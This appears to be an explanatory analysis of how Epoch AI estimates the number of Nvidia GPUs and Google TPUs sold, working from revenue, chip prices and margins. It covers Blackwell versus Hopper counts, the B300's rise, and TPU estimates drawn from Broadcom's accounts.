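- Epoch estimated from the cost of its parts that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. At a gross margin of 75% to 80%, it would sell for $25,000 to $32,000.

Both are for a B200 on its own rather than one in a GB200 system. Epoch considers the second method less reliable because nobody outside Nvidia knows the company's margin on this chip.

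Epoch estimates the GB300's price at $38,000 to $49,000 per chip by adding 10% to 20% to its GB200 prices. The bank HSBC estimated $3 million per GB300 rack, about 15% more than its figure for the GB200. The B300 also has roughly 100 GB more memory than the B200, which adds about $6,000 to its price by the same reasoning as for the H200. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per chip, but it buys fewer AI chips than the hyperscalers and probably gets smaller discounts.

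### One quarter from start to finish

The quarter from February to April 2025 is a good example because Nvidia disclosed more than usual about it. Compute revenue was about $34.1 billion, and removing 2.5% for software and cloud leaves $33.3 billion. Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue, according to Nvidia, which also reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales (Nvidia, 2025). The remainder came mostly from H100s and H200s.

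| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 in GB200 systems | $23.3 billion | $37,200 | 626,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.4 billion | $25,600 | 211,000 |
| Total | $33.3 billion | | 1.24 million |

H20s made up about a third of the chips but only 14% of the revenue. Dividing the whole $33.3 billion by the price of a GB200 chip would have given about 900,000 chips instead of 1.24 million. It would also have overestimated total computing power, because the H20 is much slower than the GB200.

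### Counting the Hopper generation

Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of compute revenue to the H100 and H200 up to October 2025. The number of chips then depends on the average price:

- At $30,000 each, $126 billion pays for 4.2 million chips.
- At $25,000 each, it pays for 5.0 million chips.

A $5,000 difference in the assumed average price per chip, well within the range of published prices, changes the estimated count by 800,000 chips. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million chips, which implies an average price of about $29,300.

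In late 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion. This gives an average of $25,000 per GPU, but both numbers look rounded. If the true count was between 3.5 million and 4.5 million and the revenue between $95 billion and $105 billion, the average price could have been from $21,000 to $30,000.

Huang's $100 billion is also $26 billion less than Epoch's estimate of Hopper revenue. Epoch suggests several possible reasons, which can be roughly tested with the figures it cites. Server parts at the 10% limit would account for about $13 billion, although Huang's total should arguably include them. One analyst expected L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023, which Epoch's method counts as revenue from other chips. Subtracting both leaves about $110 billion, which Huang could plausibly have rounded to $100 billion. Dividing $110 billion by 4.3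 million chips gives about $25,600 each, close to Huang's average.

Epoch could also have assigned too little revenue to the A100 or Blackwell, or underestimated Nvidia's software income. None of these explanations is certain, but the revenue gap could exist without a large error in the number of chips.

### Comparing the model with Huang's figures

Huang gave totals for Hopper and Blackwell sales through October 2025, excluding China. His slide listed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he counted the two dies, or pieces of silicon, in each chip separately, so the total was 3 million chips.

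| Generation | Huang | Epoch's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8% higher |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% lower |

The close match between Epoch's Hopper estimate and Huang's figure doesn't independently confirm the model, because Epoch used Huang's figure when setting its prices. Epoch reported in a changelog entry dated 29 January 2026 that an error in its code had applied higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Correcting the error produced an estimate of more H100s and H200s than Nvidia appeared to have sold, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, and the cumulative count hardly changed.

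The Blackwell comparison is a better test, and the model falls short by 460,000 chips. Rounding could explain part of the gap. If Huang rounded to the nearest million dies, 6 million could mean as few as 5.5 million, or 2.75 million chips, which would cut the shortfall by slightly more than half. But Epoch points out that the head of a public company would more likely round sales down than up.

### Why the model may undercount Blackwell

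Epoch offers three other explanations: it may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, buyers may have chosen more of the cheaper Blackwell variants, or its estimates of Blackwell prices may be too high.

Nvidia's disclosures make the first explanation unlikely. At the model's average Blackwell price of about $39,000, the missing chips would have cost $18 billion, but Nvidia's revenue from H100s and H200s between February and October 2025 was only about $13 billion. Even if all of that revenue had come from Blackwell, it would not cover the missing chips. Roughly $5 billion of it came in the first quarter of the period and about $6 billion in the second. In the third, Hopper revenue was only about $2 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. Blackwell sales began in the quarter before this period, and Nvidia put Blackwell revenue for that quarter at $11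 billion, which leaves little room for error in that figure.

The same evidence helps to pin down total Blackwell revenue:

| Quarter | Estimated Blackwell revenue |
|---|---|
| November 2024 to January 2025 | $11 billion |
| February to April 2025 | $23 billion |
| May to July 2025 | about $27 billion |
| August to October 2025 | about $40 billion |
| Total | about $101 billion |

The figure for the last quarter is the $43.0 billion of compute revenue in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, minus income from Hopper, software and cloud. The total is almost the same as the $100 billion you get by multiplying Epoch's Blackwell counts by its midpoint prices, so the revenue side of the estimate looks sound. If Nvidia shipped 3 million chips, it earned about $33,000 to $34,000 from each.

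Cheaper variants probably don't lower the average price enough to match Huang's count. If standalone chips sold for $30,000, nearly two thirds of all Blackwell chips would have had to be standalone to match it, but there is evidence that most went into NVL72 racks. The split between B200s and B300s also makes too little difference. Even if every chip had been a B200 at $37,200, the revenue would have paid for only about 2.7 million chips, and Nvidia said that B300s made up two thirds of Blackwell revenue by the last quarter.

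The remaining factor is price. HSBC estimates that a GB200 rack sells for $2.6 million and a GB300 rack for $3 million, or about $36,000 and $42,000 per chip. At these prices, the same revenue pays for about 2.6 million chips, or 3.2 million if 18% of the price is removed for networking. Huang's figure of 3 million falls between these two counts. Epoch's range rests mainly on SemiAnalysis's higher rack prices, which give a lower count.

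The pace of installation also suggests lower prices. Nvidia said that by April 2025 hyperscalers were deploying almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week. At 1,000 racks a week, they would install 936,000 chips in 13 weeks, worth about $35 billion at $37,200 each. That is more than Nvidia's entire compute revenue in the following quarter, about $34 billion. This is weak evidence because the pace may not have lasted the whole quarter, but it agrees with HSBC's figures. The most likely explanation is that Epoch's Blackwell prices were about 10% to 15% too high, and rounding and cheaper variants may account for the rest.

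Accepting both of Huang's figures would add 460,000 Blackwell chips, or about 1.15 million H100e, and remove 300,000 Hopper chips. The net increase of about 850,000 H100e is nearly 6% of the January 2026 world total of 15 million. The increase would be smaller if many of the added Blackwell chips were the weaker B100, which Epoch groups with the B200.

### Nvidia sales after October 2025

Later information has not closed the Blackwell gap. The January revision concerned Hopper prices, and the next changelog entry, on 23 March 2026, concerned Amazon's chips. Epoch AI chose not to investigate the difference further because it considered the two results fairly close and was trying to model all of Nvidia's sales over time. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million GPUs by mid-2028, but planned purchases don't show how many Blackwell chips had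 shipped by October 2025. It is also necessary to check whether a figure like this counts chips or dies.

Extending the method through 2026 is harder, partly because the split between compute and networking revenue is missing and partly because compute revenue now includes more money from products other than GPUs. Leaving that money in would overstate the number of GPUs sold. Nvidia's Grace CPUs brought in over $5 billion in the year to July 2026, about 2% of compute revenue, though the price of a GB200 or GB300 system already covers some of it. Nvidia has begun shipping its newer Vera CPUs on their own as well, and it expects CPU revenue to more than double in its next fiscal year. It also planned to start volume shipments of Groq 3 LPX, a rack of specialized inference chips, by October.

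Chip prices are changing too. Nvidia began shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in August 2026 and expected its Vera Rubin systems to make up about 20% of data center revenue in the quarter ending in October. That would be roughly $21.5 billion, including networking. Dividing the compute portion by a Blackwell price would give the wrong number of chips. Memory has also become much more expensive, and Nvidia told investors that price increases would take effect in the quarter starting in February 2027. A model that kept its 2025 prices would overstate the number of chips sold from then on.

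## How the B300 overtook the H100 in Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's B300 overtook the H100 in new sales between May and October 2025, about three years after the first H100s shipped. Epoch AI infers this from remarks Nvidia's executives made to investors, which it uses to estimate each chip's share of revenue.

### From remarks to revenue shares

The remarks that Epoch AI relies on differ in how much they reveal:

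- Some give a dollar amount, such as the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025.
- Some give a percentage, such as Blackwell's "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in the next quarter.
- Some only compare two chips. By January 2023, H100 revenue was "much higher" than A100 revenue, so the H100 earned more than half of what the two chips earned together, but the exact share is a guess.
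- Some only give a direction. In September 2023, Nvidia described the A100 generation as being at its "tail end".

Epoch estimates the other chips' shares from what is left. The shares for 2025 are more reliable than those for 2022 and 2023 because Nvidia gave more numbers for that year.

The A100, which first shipped in June 2020, brought in most of the revenue until late 2022. The H100 was shipping by October 2022, and the H100 and H200 together made up about 80% of revenue in 2023 and 2024. Most of the rest came from slower chips for China. The A800 and H800 made up about 20% until the United States banned their export in October 2023, and the H20 made up about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025. These shares are rough averages. In early 2023, for example, the shares for the H100 and the chips for China add up to 100%, but Nvidia was still selling the A100.

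The 80% share fits Epoch's other figures. Nvidia earned about $141 billion from compute in those two years, and 80% of that is $113 billion. Adding about $13 billion for February to October 2025 gives $126 billion, the same as Epoch's total for the H100 and H200.

Nvidia doesn't report the H200 separately, so any "H100" share based on Epoch's data covers both chips, and the H100's own share must be smaller. It may have been close to zero by late 2025. Nvidia received a license around then to export H200s, but not H100s, to China, and Epoch suggests this could mean that Nvidia had stopped making the H100.

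### The change of generation, quarter by quarter

The table shows each chip's approximate share of compute revenue. Software and the H20 account for most of the remainder.

| Quarter | H100 and H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to January 2025 | about 50% | about 33% | none |
| February to April 2025 | 16% | 68% | none |
| May to July 2025 | 18% | 40% | 40% |
| August to October 2025 | 5% | 31% | 62% |

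The B200 had overtaken the H100 and H200 by April 2025, before the B300 was on sale. The B300 then took over from the B200.

The equal split between the B200 and B300 for May to July is the weakest figure in the table. Epoch puts the B300's share of Blackwell revenue at "perhaps roughly half" and cites a remark about "tens of billions" in sales. But total Blackwell revenue that quarter was only about $27 billion, so even $20 billion of B300 sales would have been three quarters of it. The B300's share can't have been that high if it overtook the B200 only in the following quarter, as Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) states.

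The B300 may have made up well under half of Nvidia's Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025. According to AlphaStreet's transcript of the August earnings call, Nvidia said that factories had switched to B300 systems in late July and early August. If the B300's share was below about 22%, it earned less than the $6 billion from H100s and H200s that quarter, and did not overtake them until the next quarter, August to October.

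This uncertainty has little effect on the world total. If Nvidia sold no B300s before August, the same revenue would have paid for about 50,000 more Blackwell chips, because the B200 is cheaper.

### Testing the two claims

In January 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the B300 accounted for "the majority of AI compute capacity sold by Nvidia". The Decoder wrote that it generated most of Nvidia's AI revenue and that the H100 had fallen below 10%. Either claim could be true without the other, because a chip that costs more than others for the same speed has a larger share of revenue than of computing power.

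In August to October 2025, the latest quarter available to Epoch, Nvidia's compute revenue was $43.0 billion, or about $41.9 billion without software and cloud services. Nvidia put Hopper sales at about $2 billion, which leaves $39.9 billion for Blackwell. It also said that GB300 systems made up roughly two thirds of Blackwell revenue. Epoch's midpoint prices and 8-bit ratios then give the following results.

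| Chip | Revenue | Share of compute revenue | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $26.6 billion | 62% | 616,000 | 1.56 million | 61% |
| B200 | $13.3 billion | 31% | 358,000 | 0.90 million | 36% |
| H100 and H200 | $2.0 billion | 5% | 78,000 | 0.08 million | 3% |

The B300 earned most of Nvidia's compute revenue this quarter and provided most of the computing power. Both claims would hold even if its share of Blackwell revenue were moderately below two thirds, because the first requires only about 54% and the second about 55%. An error in Blackwell prices would matter even less if it affected the B200 and B300 equally, because their shares would stay almost the same.

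The revenue claim depends on what "AI revenue" includes. Nvidia's data center revenue was $51.2 billion including networking, and the B300's $26.6 billion is only 52% of that. That share probably understates the B300's full contribution, because some of the networking revenue came from equipment inside B300 racks.

Epoch AI's charts use calendar quarters, which changes the shares slightly. July to September 2025 combines 27 days at the May to July rate with 65 days at the next quarter's rate. On that basis, the B300 makes up about 56% of both revenue and computing power, and the H100 and H200 make up about 8% of revenue, still under 10%. In the May to July quarter alone, the B300 fell short of a majority, with at most 40% of revenue, and Hopper was above 10%, at 18%.

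Nvidia's production figures provide a separate check on the chip count. The 974,000 Blackwell chips in the table would fill about 13,500 racks of 72, or 1,040 racks a week. According to AlphaStreet's transcript, Nvidia was producing about 1,000 racks a week in August 2025 and expected production to increase during the quarter. If it did, the true number of chips was probably somewhat higher than Epoch's prices imply.

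### Chips sold so far and chips in use

The B300 has a majority only of new sales, and Epoch's totals for everything sold up to October 2025 are very different. The shares below exclude the A100 and the chips made for China.

| Chip | Chips sold | Share of chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | 63% | 4.3 million | 40% |
| B200 | 1.6 million | 23% | 4.0 million | 38% |
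| B300 | 0.94 million | 14% | 2.4 million | 22% |

Hopper chips still outnumbered Blackwell chips by 1.7 to 1. They provided more computing power than either Blackwell model, but less than the two combined. Someone who read "the majority of AI compute capacity sold by Nvidia" as covering all sales to date would overestimate the B300's share almost threefold.

The B300's share of chips in use was even smaller. If installation takes three months, none of the chips sold from August to October were running by the end of October. About 320,000 B300s would then have been in use, providing 10% of the computing power of these three groups, compared with 52% from the H100 and H200.

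The B300's share would rise if older chips went out of use, but there is little sign that this was happening. Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that customers were fully using its chips from all recent generations, including A100s shipped six years earlier. Nvidia has an interest in persuading customers that its chips last a long time, but rental prices also suggest that owners have little reason to switch off older chips. According to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报電话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the November 2026 earnings call, some customers renewed multi-year rentals of Hopper chips at up to twice the original price.

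### What the B300 changed

The B300 has 50% more high-bandwidth memory (fast memory mounted beside the processor) and a 50% higher peak 4-bit speed than the B200, according to remarks by Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, in The Tech Sales Newsletter's *The golden age of silicon*.

The B200 is as fast as the B300 at 8-bit calculations, and the B300 costs 16% more at Epoch's midpoint prices, so a buyer who cared only about 8-bit speed would have done better with the B200. The B300's advantage is that its larger memory has room for more conversations. If eight chips share a model with 500 billion weights, as in the earlier example, a B200 with 192 GB has room for about 39 conversations, and a B300 with 288 GB has room for about 68. If memory size limits the number of users, the B300 can serve about 74% more of them.

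The B300 was also easy to adopt. Kress said GB300 systems had the same size, electrical specifications and mechanical specifications as GB200 systems. Cloud companies could therefore put them into data centers designed for the earlier model, and manufacturers could keep much of their existing process. The move from Hopper to Blackwell had been harder because it meant replacing eight-chip servers with racks of 72 chips.

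Nvidia gave customers other reasons to move on from Hopper. It said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the cloud company CoreWeave was getting 10 times the H100's inference performance from GB300s on reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. It also promised 10 times as much output per unit of energy as Hopper, which matters to a company that can't get more electricity for its data center. Nvidia reported that the B300 generation finished training tests five times as fast as Hopper. That is twice what the 8-bit ratio would suggest, partly because Nvidia used 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips can't speed up. All these figures come from the seller and probably show the B300 at its best.

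The speed of the change also reflects which chips Nvidia chose to make. Its cloud customers had sold out their capacity in late 2025, so buyers who wanted chips soon had to take what was available. Once the factories had switched to the B300, its share would have risen even if some customers had been content with the B200.

### The B300 and Rubin in 2026

Rubin first brought in substantial revenue in the quarter from August to October 2026. In the previous quarter's results, Nvidia had said Rubin was still "ramping into full production". Eastmoney puts Rubin's revenue in its first quarter of volume shipments at nearly $20 billion, which Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, calls a record debut. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a copy of Nvidia's announcement, calls Rubin the fastest product launch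 in the company's history.

Rubin's $20 billion was slightly less than 19% of data center revenue, compared with Nvidia's forecast of about 20%. In August, Nvidia expected total revenue of $108 billion, including about $100 billion from data centers, which implied about $20 billion from Rubin. Rubin's sales matched that amount, but its share was smaller because total revenue reached $115.8 billion.

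The B300 probably still brought in most of Nvidia's compute revenue that quarter. If networking made up a fifth of Rubin revenue, as it did for data centers overall, Rubin contributed about $16 billion of roughly $86 billion in compute revenue, leaving $70 billion for everything else. The B300 would need $43 billion of that, or 61%, to keep its majority. It already had about two thirds of Blackwell revenue a year earlier, when its share was still rising.

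The B300's majority is unlikely to last. Even if it made up 90% of compute revenue outside Rubin, it would fall below half of all compute revenue once Rubin's share passed 44%. It could lose its majority of computing power earlier if Rubin provides more 8-bit speed per dollar than the B300.

By then the B300 had probably also overtaken Hopper in total chips sold. In October 2025 it was about 3.4 million chips behind, which would cost $145 billion at Epoch's midpoint price. If the B300 kept two thirds of hardware revenue outside Rubin, its sales would have reached that amount in September 2026, or in July with a 90% share. Both dates assume a constant B300 price and ignore the small number of Hopper chips sold in the meantime.

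### H200 sales to China

The license to sell H200s in China could have revived Hopper sales. Epoch AI expected sales there in 2026, but Nvidia assumed no data center compute revenue from China in its August and November 2026 forecasts. Nvidia may still have made sales there that it considered too uncertain to forecast.

Permission to sell has not always led to orders. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October 2025. Nvidia said that large orders had never arrived and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

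Epoch combines the H100 and H200 in one figure, so any H200 sales in China could make it look as if demand for the H100 had returned. Those sales would have to be very large to change the overall picture. Hopper sales would have had to reach about $8.6 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026 to make up 10% of compute revenue again, nearly twice what Nvidia earned from the H20 in early 2025.

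## Estimating Google's TPUs from Broadcom's accounts

Google discloses neither its TPU volumes nor what it pays for the chips, so a count has to start from the accounts of its supplier, Broadcom. Google designs the overall architecture of each TPU. Broadcom turns it into a chip that a factory can make, orders production from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Epoch AI works from Broadcom's quarterly AI revenue to a number of chips:

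TPUs sold = Broadcom's AI revenue × custom chips' share of it × TPUs' share of custom chips ÷ average price per TPU

Only the first term comes directly from published accounts. Errors in the other terms matter a lot because, by Epoch AI's estimate, Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly as TPUs.

### How much of Broadcom's revenue comes from TPUs

Broadcom's AI revenue covers networking equipment as well as custom AI chips, which the company calls XPUs. Its executives have put the XPU share at about 65% to 70%. For fiscal 2024, which ended around the start of November 2024, the calculation goes as follows:

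1. Broadcom's AI revenue was $12.2 billion.
2. At 65% to 70%, XPUs brought in $7.9 billion to $8.5 billion.
3. Broadcom had two main XPU customers, Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, which leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

If Meta spent part of its $987 million on networking equipment, the last step subtracts too much and underestimates Google's spending by at most $1 billion.

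Broadcom's AI revenue rose to about $20 billion in fiscal 2025. Broadcom put the XPU share at 65% in the third quarter, so XPUs probably brought in about $13 billion over the year. Epoch has no 2025 figure from Meta to subtract, so it estimates Google's part in other ways. Google's capital spending grew by about 75%, and applying that growth to its 2024 TPU spending gives $12 billion to $13 billion. A figure of $13 billion would leave nothing for Meta, so $12 billion is more plausible. Estimates that Google accounts for about 90% of XPU revenue also give roughly $12 billion, and other analysts' models range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

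### What Google pays for a TPU

Nobody publishes a price list for TPUs. Epoch AI first estimates what each model costs to produce, by adding up four parts:

- The processor die, which is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC charges by the wafer, a large disc that it cuts into dies. If a wafer cost $16,000 and held 60 dies, of which 48 worked, each working die would cost $333. (These numbers are invented.) Large dies cost more because fewer fit on a wafer and more of them have defects.
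- High-bandwidth memory, at a price per gigabyte that depends on its generation.
- Advanced packaging, the TSMC process that joins the die to the memory.
- Other parts and work, such as the circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing.

Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs, turns this cost into a price:

Price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to produce sells for $1,000 ÷ 0.4 = $2,500. At 50% it sells for $2,000, and at 65% for about $2,860.

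Epoch thinks the margin is around 60% and uses a range of 50% to 65%. It bases this mostly on remarks by Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan. In early 2024 Tan said that custom chips could earn margins similar to Broadcom's overall gross margin, then about 75%. During 2025 Broadcom repeatedly said that XPUs earned less than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggested margin of 45% to 50% and said the AI business's margin would be fairly consistent with that of Broadcom's other chips, which was 68% that quarter. Epoch takes this to mean 60% to 65%. Later that year, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom executives acknowledged that growing XPU sales had affected the company's overall margin, because some of its other products earn more.

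The table gives Epoch's costs and prices for four models. The last two columns show these costs and prices divided by each model's computing power in Epoch's January 2026 data.

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950 to $1,400 | $2,000 to $3,500 | $2,700 | 0.20 | $13,600 |
| v5p | $2,300 to $2,900 | $5,000 to $7,600 | $6,000 | 0.46 | $12,900 |
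| v6e | $1,600 to $1,900 | $3,400 to $5,000 | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| v7 | $4,600 to $5,500 | $9,800 to $14,700 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,100 |

These prices leave out networking between chips, because Broadcom counts that revenue separately.

### The disagreement over the v7

A semiconductor research firm that Epoch cites without naming estimated almost the same prices for the three older chips: $3,000, $6,000 and $4,000. It estimated only $8,000 for the v7, which Google calls Ironwood. One analyst put the v7 at $13,000, and the news site The Information reported $12,000.

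The higher figures fit Tan's statements better. If a v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, a price of $8,000 would leave Broadcom a margin of 31% to 43%, below even the range Tan rejected. To earn a 60% margin at that price, Broadcom would have to make the chip for $3,200.

Memory could explain such a low cost, depending on who buys it. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* lists the v7 with 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. At $15 per gigabyte, the middle of Epoch's range for Nvidia's chips, this memory would cost about $2,900, more than half of the production cost. CRN mentions in passing that Broadcom "doesn't supply memory to customers". If this applies to the memory inside a TPU, Broadcom's revenue covers only the other parts. At a 60% margin, its price for a v7 would then be about $5,400, and the same revenue would represent more than twice as many chips.

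That reading is hard to reconcile with the reports of $12,000 and $13,000, unless those figures include memory that Google buys elsewhere. The remark may also refer to ordinary server memory. Still, the cost model needs to account for who supplies the memory, especially now that memory prices have risen. If Broadcom supplies it and charges its usual 60% margin, an increase of $10 per gigabyte adds about $4,800 to the price of a v7.

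### Which TPUs Google was buying

The average price depends on the production mix, meaning which models Broadcom was shipping. Nvidia tells investors a lot about its mix, but Google and Broadcom have said little about theirs, so Epoch relies heavily on press reports and conversations with experts.

These sources indicate that TPU production tends to switch quickly from one model to the next, with little overlap, as it did from the v5e to the v6e in late 2024. Nvidia and AMD usually sell an old and a new chip side by side for several quarters while production of the new one builds up. However, Google has had cheaper inference chips, such as the v5e and v6e, made at the same time as larger training chips, such as the v5p.

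Google's announcements help date the production of each TPU model, but production usually starts before or around the time Google offers a preview to cloud customers. Broadcom was already making the v5e in meaningful numbers several months before its preview in August 2023, so dating production from the announcement would assign too many chips to the older model.

The version of the data that Epoch AI generated on 28 January 2026 has the mix changing as follows, in thousands of chips:

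| Quarter | v5e | v5p | v6e | v7 | All TPUs | Thousand H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 358 | 160 | 40 | – | 559 | 183 |
| October to December 2024 | 301 | 134 | 173 | – | 609 | 283 |
| January to March 2025 | 96 | 96 | 405 | – | 597 | 440 |
| April to June 2025 | – | 32 | 659 | – | 691 | 627 |
| July to September 2025 | – | – | 729 | 51 | 781 | 796 |

The number of chips grew by 40% in a year while their computing power more than quadrupled. Most of that growth depends on Epoch's dates for the v6e. A billion dollars buys about 370,000 v5e chips with 74,000 H100e of compute, or 244,000 v6e chips with 226,000 H100e. Moving a billion dollars from v5e to v6e chips therefore triples the compute and cuts the number of chips by a third.

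This is why the revision of 29 January 2026 raised the estimate of TPU compute much more than the estimate of the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the revision also slightly lowered Broadcom's assumed margins, which reduced the estimated price per chip and so increased the chip count.

The mix of TPU versions is still partly unsettled. Epoch writes that v5p production continued at a fairly constant rate through fiscal 2025, which ended on 2 November, but the January table shows it shrinking and then stopping by July.

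### From spending to a number of chips

Google spent about $7.25 billion on TPUs in Broadcom's fiscal 2024. Over calendar 2024, about 66% of the TPUs in Epoch's January data were v5e, 24% were v5p and 10% were v6e, which gives an average price of about $3,600. Dividing the spending by that price gives 2.0 million chips. Epoch's rows for calendar 2024 add up to a higher total, 2.2 million, partly because Broadcom's fiscal year ends about two months earlier and sales were growing.

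The inputs to this calculation are uncertain, so Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation, as it does for Nvidia. Here it varies the XPU share, Google's part of that share, production costs, margins and the mix of TPU models. In each run it scales the models' shares so that they add up to 100%.

For July to September 2025, the simulation gave 729,000 v6e chips, with an interval of 563,000 to 921,000, and 51,000 v7 chips, with an interval of 24,000 to 78,000. The v7's interval is much wider in proportion because production had only just begun, so a small error in its share of the mix changes its count by a large percentage. The intervals reflect only the ranges that Epoch puts in, so if its experts were all wrong about the date of a switch, more repetitions would not reveal the error.

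### What a wrong v7 price would do

The v7's price had little effect on the January 2026 estimate because the data ran only to 2 November 2025 and included about 80,000 v7s. Replacing the median v7 price of $11,737 with $8,000, while keeping each TPU model's share of the chips the same, would add about 70,000 TPUs of all kinds. These would provide roughly 70,000 H100e, about 0.4% of the total of about 18 million H100e for all makers' chips in that version of the data.

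The same error matters far more when most TPUs are v7s. Suppose Broadcom earns $9.6 billion from them in one quarter.

| Price of a v7 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 1.20 million | 2.80 million |
| $12,000 | 0.80 million | 1.87 million |
| $13,000 | 0.74 million | 1.72 million |

Using the lowest price instead of Epoch's median increases the count by half, or 400,000 chips in a single quarter.

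### Shipments in 2026

Somala and You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (4 November 2026) that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. The total computing power of these shipments doubled to 2 million H100e. The fiscal quarter ended on 2 August, so it overlaps with the third calendar quarter by only about a month.

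The average chip went from about 2.1 H100e, which fits a mix of about four fifths v7s and one fifth v6es, to 2.5. That is higher than the v7's rating, so some of the chips must have been faster than the v7. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Tan as saying that Broadcom delivered the v7 in high volume that quarter and began production shipments of its successor, the v8i.

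The number of chips was about 800,000, barely changed from 781,000 in the January data for July to September 2025, but they had 2.5 times the computing power.

Broadcom's published figures allow a rough estimate of Google's TPUs. Broadcom's AI revenue was $16.7 billion in the third quarter, about 50% more than in the second, and XPUs, its custom AI chips, made up 73% of it. MarketBeat reports that networking was close to 40% of AI revenue in the second quarter, which leaves about 60% for XPUs. HSBC had estimated that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue in 2026.

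| | Second fiscal quarter | Third fiscal quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $11.1 billion | $16.7 billion |
| XPU revenue | $6.7 billion | $12.2 billion |
| TPU revenue at 78% | $5.2 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Average price | $10,400 | $12,000 |
| TPUs | 500,000 | 790,000 |

The results are close to the 485,000 and 800,000 that Somala and You's figures imply. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the average price for the second quarter uses a mix of chips derived from their own estimate, and the average price for the third quarter treats every chip as a v7, though the v8i has more memory and probably costs more.

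Applying the usual XPU share of 67.5% to every quarter can be misleading. It would put growth in the number of TPUs between the two quarters at only about 30%, half the increase that Somala and You found.

Outside counts are a looser check. Wallstreetcn's *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”*, a Chinese news report, puts TPU shipments at about 2.4 million in 2025. Epoch's January data has 2.35 million up to 2 November. If shipments continued at the same rate, the full-year total would be about 2.9 million, a fifth more than Wallstreetcn's figure.

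For 2026, Wallstreetcn's figure is instead the higher one. It gives a forecast of 4.3 million TPUs, while Somala and You's two quarters add up to 1.3 million. If shipments then grew in line with Broadcom's AI revenue, which the company expected to reach $21.7 billion in its fourth quarter, they would be about 1 million in that quarter, and the year's total would still be well below the forecast. The forecast is not strong evidence that Epoch's count is too low, because Wallstreetcn doesn't explain where its totals come from and its report is about a far higher forecast for 2028 that market observers had ridiculed.

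### Sales to other companies

The method was simplest when Google was the only company buying TPUs, but in 2025 the AI developer Anthropic also began ordering them from Broadcom. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic committed to over a million TPUs, buying around 400,000 outright and renting the rest from Google Cloud. Google's purchases already include the rented chips, so adding Anthropic's full commitment to Google's total would count them twice.

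The chips that Anthropic buys outright cause a different problem because they come in complete racks. According to *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025), Anthropic ordered $10 billion of v7 racks and then another $11 billion. If the first order covers the 400,000 chips, Anthropic is paying about $25,000 for each chip and its share of the rack, twice Epoch's price for the chip alone.

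Dividing rack revenue by a chip price would therefore double the count of chips in those racks. If $2.5 billion of the $9.5 billion in the reconstruction above came from racks at that price, it would represent 100,000 chips instead of 208,000, and the quarter's total would fall from 790,000 to about 680,000. The size of the correction depends on how Broadcom divides rack sales among XPUs, networking and other revenue.

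Google has also started selling TPU systems. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that deliveries to customers' own data centers began in the second quarter of 2026, and that Google expects to record most of the revenue in 2027. An estimate based on Broadcom's sales already includes these chips, so adding Google's sales would count them twice. Google is also building up an inventory of these systems, so some chips may sit unused for longer.

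Subtracting Broadcom's other customers is also becoming harder. Broadcom began shipping a chip called Jalapeño to OpenAI in the quarter ending in August 2026 and expected to start production shipments of a new Meta chip the following quarter, but its results don't show either company's spending separately. SemiAnalysis describes Meta as a large TPU customer too. If Meta buys any TPUs directly from Broadcom, subtracting everything it pays Broadcom would remove those TPUs from the count.

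### A second supplier

Broadcom now shares the latest TPU generation with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. Broadcom makes the v8i, which is designed for inference, and MediaTek is responsible for the v8t, which is designed for training. Broadcom's accounts will not include revenue from the v8t, so a count based on them will miss those chips.

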